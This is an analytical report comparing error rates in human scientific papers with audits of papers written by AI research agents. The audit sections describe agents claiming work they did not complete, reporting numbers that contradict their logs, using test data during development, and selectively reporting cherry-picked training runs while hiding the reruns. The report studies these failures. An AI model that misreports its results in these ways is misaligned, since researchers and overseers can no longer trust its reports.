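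The 49.6% is probably a little too high. In 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand, statcheck marked 7.2% of *p*-values as inconsistent, compared with 4.3% in the manual check. Statcheck counts "*p* = .000" as wrong, since a probability can't be exactly zero, and it doesn't recognise corrections for multiple tests. The two methods nearly agreed on gross inconsistencies (1.0% and 0.9%), so the 12.9% is more reliable. Even a gross inconsistency isn't always a major error, because the *p*-value may come from a side check rather than a test of the main hypothesis.

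Gross inconsistencies were more common among results that authors called significant (1.56%) than among other results (0.97%). Authors may round in their own favour, or check a result less carefully when it is the one they hoped for. The rates were stable or fell slightly between 1985 and 2013. *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, an earlier check of 281 articles, found about 18% of results misreported, with more inconsistencies in low-impact journals than in high-impact ones. Papers from leading journals therefore seem to be a demanding baseline, at least for this kind of error.

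The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs even less information. It applies to whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. If 25 people answer one such question, their mean must be a whole number divided by 25. A paper that reports a mean of 3.47 must be wrong somewhere, because a total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48. The error may be in the mean or in the sample size, for instance if one person skipped the question and the authors didn't mention it. With 100 or more answers, every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test can't detect errors.

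For this reason, *The GRIM Test* could check only 71 of 260 recent psychology articles. Of those, 36 (51%) appeared to have at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. That rate is close to statcheck's, but the two tests look for different mistakes, so the share of papers with at least one kind could be higher than both figures. Articles with samples small enough to test may also be less careful than others.

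Chemists report numbers that a program can check in a similar way. To confirm that they have made a new compound, they compare its precisely measured mass with the mass calculated from its formula. Mathias Christmann, a chemist at Freie Universität Berlin, used language models to help write a program that checked these masses in more than 3,000 papers published in *Organic Letters* over two years. According to the university's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025), only 40% of the papers had error-free mass measurements.

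Most readers would not care about a wrong fourth decimal, but Christmann also found measurements that appeared to confirm miscalculated values. Suppose a compound's true mass is 250.1438, but chemists miscalculate it as 250.1538 and then report measuring 250.1536. A real measurement would probably be close to the true mass, so Christmann asked whether some chemists had invented theirs. The university's account doesn't give the number of papers with this pattern, so the 60% with errors can't be divided into slips and possible fabrication.

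### Machine-learning papers

A language model can look for many more kinds of mistake than these programs can. In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in the 2,500 papers they checked. That average counts the flags that remained after a second GPT-5 reviewer removed those it judged false.

To estimate how many flags were real, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. The checker had made 316 flags in these papers, and the researchers themselves confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. Some false flags came from errors in converting the PDFs. In one case the software dropped a square root, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. To measure what share of errors the checker catches, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

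With these figures, the corrected average is 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, the checker's precision may differ in papers without a substantive flag, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

Far fewer papers had a serious mistake. The checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 27% of the whole sample, and reviewers agreed with 62 (82%) of the 76 substantive grades they checked. If that rate and the 83% precision both hold for all substantive flags, about two-thirds of those flags are right, and the checker found a substantive mistake in roughly 18% of papers. Counting the mistakes it missed or graded too low would raise that share.

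The errors counted as "substantive" varied widely in severity. In one major error, a paper on optimal control used a ratio of two probability distributions that doesn't exist when one of them puts all its weight on a single action, which invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. For example, one paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

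The number of flags has risen over time at the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and in the journal TMLR:

| Venue | Earlier papers | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 per paper (2021) | 5.9 per paper |
| ICLR | 4.1 per paper (2018) | 5.2 per paper |
| TMLR | 5.0 per paper (2022–23) | 5.5 per paper |

NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file in 2024, which gave the checker more to read and could explain part of the rise there. But the number of flags also rose when Bianchi and colleagues limited the checker to the first ten pages. Authors may have become less careful, or they may have packed more formulas and numbers into those pages. An error rate per claim would distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't have one.

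### Economics and political science

Many economics and political science journals require authors to publish their data and code, so other researchers can look for mistakes that aren't visible in the text. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), small teams of researchers reanalysed 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, most of which they chose from shortlists. They found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. In the worst cases, the code duplicated observations on a large scale, mislabelled who had received the treatment, or used a different statistical model from the one in the article.

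Not all of these errors affected the conclusions. But the true share of papers with a coding error is probably higher than 25%, because many authors shared only cleaned data and not the code that cleaned it. The articles also came from journals with strict data policies, most of which employ an editor to check that the code works. Articles in journals without such checks may well have more errors.

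Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report by *The Economist* on a more recent search, done with the research-verification firm Refine. Refine randomly selected 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several language models reviewed them, and a person then looked over the serious errors. The search flagged 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error.

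Refine's 4,158 issues come to about 42 per paper, nine times as many as GPT-5 flagged in machine learning. This doesn't necessarily mean that economists make nine times as many mistakes, because Refine's list included problems of interpretation, while Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to report only objective mistakes. Most of the 4,158 issues are also unconfirmed, because the human reviewer concentrated on the serious errors. The one-in-ten figure is more informative, but with only 100 papers, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 18%.

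### Reproduction

Reproduction means repeating a study's analysis on its original data to check whether it gives the same numbers. It can fail because the study contains an error, but more often it fails because the data or code are missing. Reproduction can also succeed despite an error, since code that mislabels the treatment group gives the same wrong answer every time. The study of 110 articles found that 85% were reproducible, even though a quarter of the studies had coding errors.

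| Papers | What the researchers had | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A sample from *Science* | Whatever authors supplied | 26% |
| 30 AI studies | Data only | 33% |
| 30 AI studies | Code and data | 86% |
| Political science, before data-sharing rules | Whatever was available | 29.6% |
| Political science, after data-sharing rules | Whatever was available | 79.8% |
| Economics and political science, 2022–23 | Mostly code and data | 85% |

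The first row comes from a study by Victoria Stodden and colleagues, and the AI figures are estimates from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). The political science rows come from *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), in which Xu and Yang built an AI workflow to fetch the materials for 384 studies, run the code and compare the output with the printed tables. Of the 251 papers whose files it could obtain, it fully reproduced 237 (94.4%).

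These rates mostly measure how well authors share and preserve their files. Code also stops working as software changes. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) cites an earlier result that only 27% of the Python code in a public archive still ran. AI-written papers usually come with all their files in working order, so they could have higher reproduction rates than human papers without being more accurate.

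AI agents have made it possible to rerun thousands of analyses. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied one workflow to 4,452 sets of data and code from the top five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). This may not contradict the 85% success rate above, because a single mismatched number in an appendix may be enough for a flag, and nobody has confirmed all the flags. Using the same workflow, they also found that removing one unit of data, such as one country, changed an estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. Such results are fragile, but they are not errors if the researchers reported them accurately.

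In July 2026, an American company had AI agents test the claims in all 168 papers chosen for talks at the machine-learning conference ICML. 程 (2026), in the Chinese news report *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, says that 92 papers had at least five claims the agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in only eight. The article presents the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, but that number depends on the 40% cutoff. Many failures came from missing files or outdated software, and four papers relied on models that were no longer online. Other failures were plain errors. One paper's selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

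Agents also make mistakes. Cowen's excerpt describes a test by Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zurich and colleagues, in which AI systems reproduced 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Problems in the AI's work and in the human work caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, but with better models, a larger share came from human mistakes. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI working alone reproduced 37% of results, and that human teams with AI help detected fewer major errors than teams without it.

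The rate also depends on how close a rerun must come to the published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared effect sizes, which express a difference between groups in standard deviations. A language model's reanalysis came within 0.05 of the published value for 24% of studies, and within 0.20 for 50%. Some reanalyses used data from later replications instead of the original data, and those matched less often, so the 24% isn't a pure reproduction rate.

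### Replication

Replication tests a finding with new data. The usual criterion for success, given in *Replication Markets* (2020), is a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By that criterion, 36% of replications succeeded in the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 psychology project, and 61% did in a 2016 experimental economics project. The largest recent effort is SCORE, in which 865 researchers examined 3,900 social-science papers from 2009 to 2018. About half of the studies they tried to replicate held up, according to Saunders's *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*.

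A failed replication doesn't necessarily mean the original finding was wrong. If every original finding were true and each replication had an 80% chance of detecting it, about a fifth of the replications would still fail.

Replication could still show whether AI-written or human findings are more often true, but researchers would have to replicate both kinds of paper with equally large samples. The three projects above can't serve as the human side of that comparison, because they replicated different kinds of study and nobody has put a matching set of AI-written papers through the same procedure.

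### Retractions and paid searches

Journals had retracted slightly more than 0.2% of the papers published in 2022, according to a count that *Nature* published in December 2023. This figure is best read as a minimum for serious problems, because journals act only on problems that someone reports and may issue a correction instead of a retraction. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025) calls the efforts to clean up the literature imperfect and resource-intensive. If 10% of papers have a grave error, as in Refine's sample, and journals retract 0.2% of all papers, then they retract at most one in fifty of the papers with grave errors.

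Retraction counts also include papers retracted for plagiarism or faked peer review, some of which may contain no false statement. Retraction rates are especially misleading for comparisons with AI-written manuscripts, most of which have never been in a journal. OpenAI's withdrawal rate of 0.4% is about twice the retraction rate for journal papers, but a company can withdraw its own preprint without waiting for an editor.

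One way to find more errors is to pay people to look for them. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to check published papers and adds a bonus when they find mistakes, much as software companies reward people who report security flaws. This gives reviewers a reason to open the data and rerun the code, which unpaid referees seldom do. However, ERROR needs the papers' authors to cooperate, and those who agree are probably more careful than most. Its results will therefore be more useful for showing what a thorough search can find than for estimating how common errors are.

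### Which human rate to use

| Type of error | Papers | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Any flagged mistake | Machine learning, 2018–2025 | 99% |
| Wrong mass data | *Organic Letters*, about 2023–2024 | 60% |
| Impossible mean | Psychology, testable articles | 51% |
| Inconsistent *p*-value | Psychology, 1985–2013 | 50% |
| Potentially substantive mistake | Machine learning, 2018–2025 | 27% flagged, perhaps 18% real |
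| Coding error | Economics and political science, 2022–2023 | 25% |
| *p*-value wrong about significance | Psychology, 1985–2013 | 13% |
| Grave error | Top economics journals, 2026 | 10% |

Half or more of human papers contain an error if every slip counts, and a sensitive enough checker will find one in almost all of them. A reasonable estimate for errors that could change a result is 10% to 25% of papers. A language model flagged errors in 6% of mathematics preprints, which is below that range. None of these studies used exactly the strict definition of a major error. Grave errors in economics probably come closest to it, while many substantive mistakes in machine learning don't meet it.

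Averaging the rows wouldn't give a human error rate, because each row leaves out most of the errors the others count. Statcheck can't detect coding errors, for example, and someone who reruns code may never notice a wrong *p*-value in the text. A single paper can also appear in several rows. If a quarter of papers had a coding error and an eighth had a *p*-value that was wrong about significance, between 25% and 37.5% would have at least one of the two errors, depending on how often they occur together.

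The periods differ too, since the psychology articles predate chatbots and the economics papers are from 2026. Anyone who audits AI-written papers should therefore pick the row with the same type of error and the closest field, then run the same checker on the AI-written papers and a new sample of human papers. For psychology papers, they could run statcheck on both groups and compare gross inconsistencies per *p*-value, using the published 1.4% to check whether the new human sample is unusual.

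## What audits of AI-written papers have found

Research agents leave behind their code, logs and result files, so an auditor can compare an AI-written paper with a record of the work it describes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, did this for 135 papers by nine agents. They found that 114 (84%) failed a research integrity check and that none met the standard of the scientists who had proposed the research.

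### The fifteen tasks

The tasks came from ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. They chose 15 papers, mostly their own, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and proposed a follow-up to each that an agent could carry out entirely in code. One follow-up was to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its results fail. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

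The researchers therefore had no correct answers to grade against either. Instead, the scientists specified what a follow-up had to show to count as a success. Claude Opus 5 turned their requirements into task descriptions and lists of criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to these. The agents could read all the requirements before they started. They also had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and as much computing power as the scientists thought the task needed. They had no time limit, and each agent could review and improve its own work up to five times.

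A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then judged each paper against three sets of criteria, called gates. For the integrity gate, it checked whether the paper described the work truthfully, for instance whether its numbers matched the logs. For the completeness gate, it checked whether the agent had delivered everything the task required, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. For the last gate, it checked whether the work met the scientist's conditions for success. A paper passed a gate only if it met every criterion. The model graded each paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if the model judged it met at least three times.

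### Results by agent

Only 21 papers passed the integrity gate, and all of them came from three agents.

| Agent | Papers past the integrity gate | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
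| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

One of the 21, by GPT-6 Astra, was also complete, but it didn't meet the scientist's conditions. Of the 135 papers, 128 failed the completeness gate because they lacked at least one required file or record. Missing records make a paper harder to audit, but they don't make it wrong, so the integrity results matter most for an error rate.

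The 84% is a rate per paper, and it depends heavily on the number of criteria. *Beyond fabrication*, which re-analysed the judge's output, counted 2,376 integrity verdicts, about 18 per paper, of which 469 (20%) were failures. If an agent has a 98% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, independently of the others, 70% of its papers will pass the gate. At 90%, 15% will pass, and at 65%, fewer than one in 2,000 will. An agent that meets two-thirds of the criteria will therefore almost certainly score zero, like one that meets none.

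Lee and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which a paper passes if it meets at least 90% of the criteria. This raised the number of papers that passed the integrity gate from 21 to 31, still all from the same three agents, and lowered the failure rate to 77%.

### The most common failures

The researchers sorted the integrity failures into seven categories. Many papers fell into more than one.

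| Integrity failure | Papers, of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for an older method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

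The judge's written reasons show that these failures varied in seriousness. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. The first two errors are probably minor, but the third could undermine the paper's main result. The integrity gate treats all three alike, so the 84% is more comparable to the human rates that count every error, which range from half of papers to nearly all of them, than to the 10% to 25% for errors that could change a result.

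*Beyond fabrication* found that outright cheating was rare. Papers failed only 1% of the criteria that looked for results typed in rather than computed, but they failed 52% of those that compared the text with the code and 38% of those that traced numbers to their source. In the Society study, the journal's editor found serious mismatches between code and claims in all three submissions it examined.

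To find out what caused the failures, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 of the runs. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the first. The check listed 41 of 41 experiments as complete, although four planned experiments had never started. An agent that relies on such a check will claim work it hasn't done, and its own records will show no sign of the error.

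In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall in the paper instead of trying to fix it. This makes the research worse, but a disclosed shortfall isn't an error.

Letting agents work for longer doesn't seem to improve the integrity of their papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest typical run, at 19.5 hours, and GPT-6 Astra the shortest, at 1.3 hours. *Beyond fabrication* found that papers from longer runs tended to have lower integrity scores overall, but this link disappeared after controlling for the agent and the task.

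### How reliable the judge is

The judge was the same model as the agent that came first, and models can favour their own output. Lee and colleagues tested the judge in two ways, but neither test rules out such bias.

The researchers first compared the judge's verdicts with those of the scientists who wrote the original papers. Each scientist received three AI-written follow-ups to their paper without knowing which agent had written them. They said whether each follow-up had achieved its goal, what its main weaknesses were and how it compared with their own paper. The researchers split these answers into separate criticisms. The judge's verdicts agreed with all 41 criticisms about the goal. Where a criterion covered the point, they also agreed with 83% of the criticisms about weaknesses and 64% of those about quality and impact.

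The perfect agreement about goals is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because no paper met all of its scientist's conditions and a judge that failed everything would agree with almost any criticism. More importantly, none of the three questions required the scientists to compare the paper with its logs, so their answers support the judge's verdicts on scientific success much better than the integrity verdicts that the 84% is based on.

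The second test checked whether the judge gave the same answer each time, which doesn't show that the answer was right. GPT-6 Astra graded 52 papers four times each and reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69%, so the researchers chose GPT-6 Astra.

A better check comes from *Beyond fabrication*, whose researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 papers at the integrity gate, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges put OpenAI's agents first:

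| Papers by | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's agents | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight agents | 27.6% | 23.9% |

A judge from a rival company also rated OpenAI's papers the cleanest, so favouritism can't explain their whole lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could mean it favours its own model family, but the difference was not statistically significant.

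The overall failure rate is much less certain than the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven of the 24 papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one of the six that GPT-6 Astra had passed. If those proportions held for all 135 papers, about 51 would pass and the failure rate would be 62% instead of 84%. Experts did not settle the disagreements, so it isn't known which model's judgments are more accurate.

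### Real numbers in the wrong place

The judge's verdicts record that a number was unsupported, but not whether the agent invented it. To find out, *Beyond fabrication* searched by hand for the source of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results, 158 came from the right place in the agent's files, 47 belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 weren't in the files.

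The researchers deliberately sampled many numbers that were easy to trace, so they weighted the results to represent all the numbers in the papers. After weighting, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Of the six missing numbers, some were quoted from earlier literature and others may have come from calculations that the agent never saved, so they weren't necessarily invented.

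One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method. Fidelity measures how close a simulated quantum state is to the intended one, and 1 is perfect. In the agent's files, 0.99920 is the result of the older method that the new one was meant to improve on. In other papers, a standard deviation appeared as an average error, and the figure given for the extra operations a quantum circuit needed matched a program's running time of 1.57 seconds.

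The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. This catches numbers that don't appear in the files, but it accepts misattributed numbers because they do appear there. In the two samples, the search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

The search also matches many numbers by coincidence, because the files are so large. Suppose they contain 10,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are about 1,000 possible values with three decimals, so each will appear about ten times, even if it is the wrong value for the claim. The researchers confirmed this by slightly changing the last digits of real claims. The search still found 88% of the altered values.

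A useful test has to check which result a number belongs to. The program in *Beyond fabrication* compares the words around a number in an AI-written paper with the labels around the same number in the agent's files. One paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder, a component that compresses data. That value appears 24 times in the files, but the best match is a setting that the agent chose before training, so the program doesn't certify the reported result.

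When the hand labels are weighted to represent the papers as a whole, about a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked support from the right source. This rough error rate per number is more useful than the 84%, because it doesn't depend on how many criteria the judge applied. But it comes from only 18 papers, and the rate probably differs greatly between agents. The program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

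Claude Opus 5.5 was one of those seven, with 14%, although it met 90% of the integrity criteria. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper, so it may have checked the headline results, which were right, and missed problems elsewhere. The 14% is also a minimum, because the program misses many numbers that people can trace.

### Selective reporting

An accurately reported result can still mislead if the agent chose that run because it looked best. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an example from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. The researchers gave two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. The researchers then compared the agents' results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

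Both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look like progress even when nothing has improved. Suppose a method leaves accuracy unchanged at 50% on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5%. An agent that reports only that run can claim a gain of about 1.5 points, and an auditor who traces the number will find that it came from a real run.

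The transcripts show that both agents recognised repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and for some of the measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but this fell to 15% after the researchers excluded the gains from repeated runs and allowed for the method's slower training. Claude Fable 5's method gave no improvement, so its central claim was false, which is a major error.

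The write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing methods the agents had built on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, but didn't mention where the idea came from.

These are only a few submissions on one task, so they don't show how common selective reporting is. GPT-6 Astra, which judged the 135 papers, recorded it for 5% of the relevant criteria. That figure may be too low, because an auditor can detect selective reporting only by comparing the paper with every run the agent made.

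*Beyond fabrication* cites a second case study as evidence of selective reporting, but this one fits that description less well than the first. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers who had written two unpublished machine-learning papers gave their research questions to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for each question. They then reviewed the agent's two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer thought the results were clearly the product of choices made after seeing the data.

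However, when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agent had started with more attractive claims and dropped them when the data didn't support them. In one case, a late result seemed to overturn the paper's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

That paper still had a serious inference error. The agent tested six hand-made signals for detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. None worked well, and the agent concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed. Six failures can't show that every other signal would fail too, and the reviewer called the conclusion "a huge leap". Most of the other complaints were about unclear writing, small datasets and poorly justified choices rather than errors.

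Claude Opus 4.8 also failed the integrity gate with all 15 of its papers in the other audit, and every paper had a mismatch between its text and code. The two studies probably got different results because Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusions more convincing, while the integrity gate counts any mismatch, including an accidental one. The agents' tasks also differed. The agents in InnovationEval had to beat a score, which gave them a reason to repeat runs until one looked good, whereas those in the shadow evaluation, as Kirgis and colleagues call their method, worked on open questions with no score to inflate.

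### Earlier audits and newer models

The first audits of AI-written papers found more basic problems. In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI. According to *Beyond fabrication*, they found that its manuscripts contained invented numerical results and experiments that didn't support the stated conclusions. Later that year, MLR-Bench tested research agents on topics from machine-learning workshops. *Beyond fabrication* reports that the agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases the MLR-Bench researchers inspected.

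The 80% from 2025 and the 84% from 2026 are weak evidence of whether anything has changed, because the tasks and standards were different. A paper could fail the 2026 audit for giving the wrong number of training rounds. Comparing models from the same company on the same tasks is a fairer way to look for progress. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity gate with 6 of its 15 papers, and the newer GPT-6 Astra passed with 11. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed with none and met 65% and 60% of the integrity criteria, while Opus 5.5 passed with four and met 90%.

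The best agent's failure rate was 27%, far below the average of 84% for all nine. The 27% figure is based on only 15 papers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. The average for all nine agents is a poor guide to the papers someone would get by using the best one.

Newer agents are also much better at the engineering. In the shadow evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems it met. Of the 11 researchers who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected it to get stuck. Its remaining mistakes were in judgment, such as giving up on a good idea after a small test. A second attempt at one of the research questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same weaknesses.

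None of these audits included the strongest models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on Epoch AI's own work, including these two, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. That test covers office tasks as well as research skills, so it doesn't show how often these models' papers are wrong.

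The kind of research also matters. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output they had checked. Some of their results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though 9 of that model's 15 papers failed the integrity gate. Much of their agents' work was theoretical, and some of it had machine-checked proofs, so there were fewer experiments to misdescribe. They were also looking for major errors, while the integrity gate counts minor ones.

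### How human papers might do at the same gates

The auditors didn't apply these criteria to any human papers, so the 84% failure rate doesn't show that AI-written papers are worse than human ones. Human papers would also fail some of the criteria, because researchers rarely keep the records that the auditors required.

Nearly all existing papers would fail the completeness gate, because few researchers write a timestamped plan before a computational study, save the log of every training run and list everything they tried. The agents knew about these requirements from the start and still usually missed some, while the researchers who wrote existing papers never had a reason to meet them.

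The criteria about numbers would often be impossible to judge in human papers. If a psychologist copies a test statistic and its *p*-value from the wrong analysis, the two still match, so statcheck doesn't flag them. Only the original output would reveal the mistake. The 9.7% of *p*-values that statcheck found inconsistent is therefore not comparable to the quarter to a third of AI-reported numbers that lacked the right source. An auditor without the logs could count untraceable numbers as failures, which would make human papers look very bad, or leave them out, which would make human papers look better than they are.

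Mismatches between text and code would be common in human papers too. About a quarter of the economics and political science studies that other researchers reanalysed had coding errors, and one of the papers chosen for talks at ICML in 2026 understated the number of parameters trained by a factor of about eight. Unlike the integrity gate, the checks that found these errors didn't compare every description in the text with the code, so they probably missed small discrepancies such as nine repetitions instead of ten.

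Because a paper must meet all 18 criteria to pass the gate, a little carelessness would be enough for a human paper to fail. If failures on the criteria were independent, a research team that met 95% of them would fail with 60% of its papers, and one that met 98% would fail with 30%. On the same assumption, human papers would have to fail about one criterion in ten to do as badly as the nine agents did on average. Human papers would probably do best on claims of completed work, since people who run their own experiments usually know which ones they finished.

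Many AI-written papers would also be hard to audit. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had publicly released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. The 135 papers are unusual because their complete working files are public.

Part of the missing comparison would be easy to make, because the benchmark already includes the original papers behind the 15 tasks, along with code and data. The same judge could check whether those papers match their code. However, the original researchers had time to tidy their files before releasing them, which would favour them, and 15 papers are too few for a precise rate. A stronger test would be to give human teams the same follow-ups and the same list of required records, then have specialists grade both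 sets of papers without knowing who wrote them.

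## Error rates in mathematics

The central claim of a mathematics paper can fail because the theorem is false, or because the theorem is true but the proof doesn't establish it. False theorems are much easier to detect, because a single counterexample refutes one.

### Counterexamples in arXiv papers

In Proofs and Prompts, Gehrunger describes MathArena's search for counterexamples, which used GPT-6.1 Sol. The search covered 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 and 137 from August and September 2026. Each counterexample went through a verification step before it was graded.

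| Worst problem found | 656 earlier papers | 137 later papers |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Edge case: clear intent, literal gap | 183 (27.90%) | 30 (21.90%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |

The 1.46% rate of major errors in the later papers is based on only two papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.2%. This overlaps with the interval for the earlier papers, which is roughly 4% to 8%. If the true rate hadn't changed, two or fewer of the later papers would have major errors by chance about 2% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for the changes in the other grades, though, because the share of papers with any counterexample fell from 64% to 39%, a drop of more than five standard errors.

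Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that some authors now run their drafts through a model before posting them and fix what it finds. He adds that recent work is more often partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument.

Hidden errors in AI-generated arguments probably can't account for the whole drop. Even if a quarter of the 137 papers, roughly the share of arXiv papers that acknowledged using AI, had AI-generated arguments and GPT-6.1 Sol missed every error in them, it should still have found major errors in about 6 papers and a counterexample of some kind in about 66. It found them in 2 and 54. The share of papers with AI-generated arguments may be lower than a quarter, since many authors who acknowledge AI used it only for wording or for finding references, though undisclosed use would raise it.

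The severity grades are consistent with authors using a model to check their papers first. Major errors fell by three quarters, minor ones by about half and edge cases by about a fifth. An author who gets a list of problems from a model will fix a false theorem, but may leave a gap in the literal wording that every specialist reads as intended. If the model were just worse at reading AI-generated arguments, there would be no obvious reason for serious errors to fall the most. This evidence is only suggestive, because the major row contains just two papers.

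Even if Gehrunger is right, the true error rate probably fell by less than the flagged rate, because authors who check with a similar model mostly remove the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol would have found. Specialists could estimate how much the true error rate fell by checking a sample of papers from both periods.

### Failed proofs of true theorems

Papers that give a flawed proof of a true theorem seem to be common, and a search for counterexamples misses them. The mathematician Thomas Hales wrote in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that incorrect proofs of correct statements are too abundant to catalogue. He quoted the remark by Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Math Reviews*, that proofs are wrong "half the time". For example, Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for more than a decade before Percy Heawood found the flaw, and the theorem turned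 out to be true.

Boas gave only a remark, but a small measurement is available from the same journal's reviews of published mathematics papers. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, quoted on the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein's web page about errors in proofs, went through 51 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman. Lamport judged that Bergman had found an error in 17 of the papers, or a third (95% confidence interval about 21% to 48%). One careful reader was enough to find these errors after publication. The figure covers one reviewer's area of algebra and doesn't separate major errors from minor ones.

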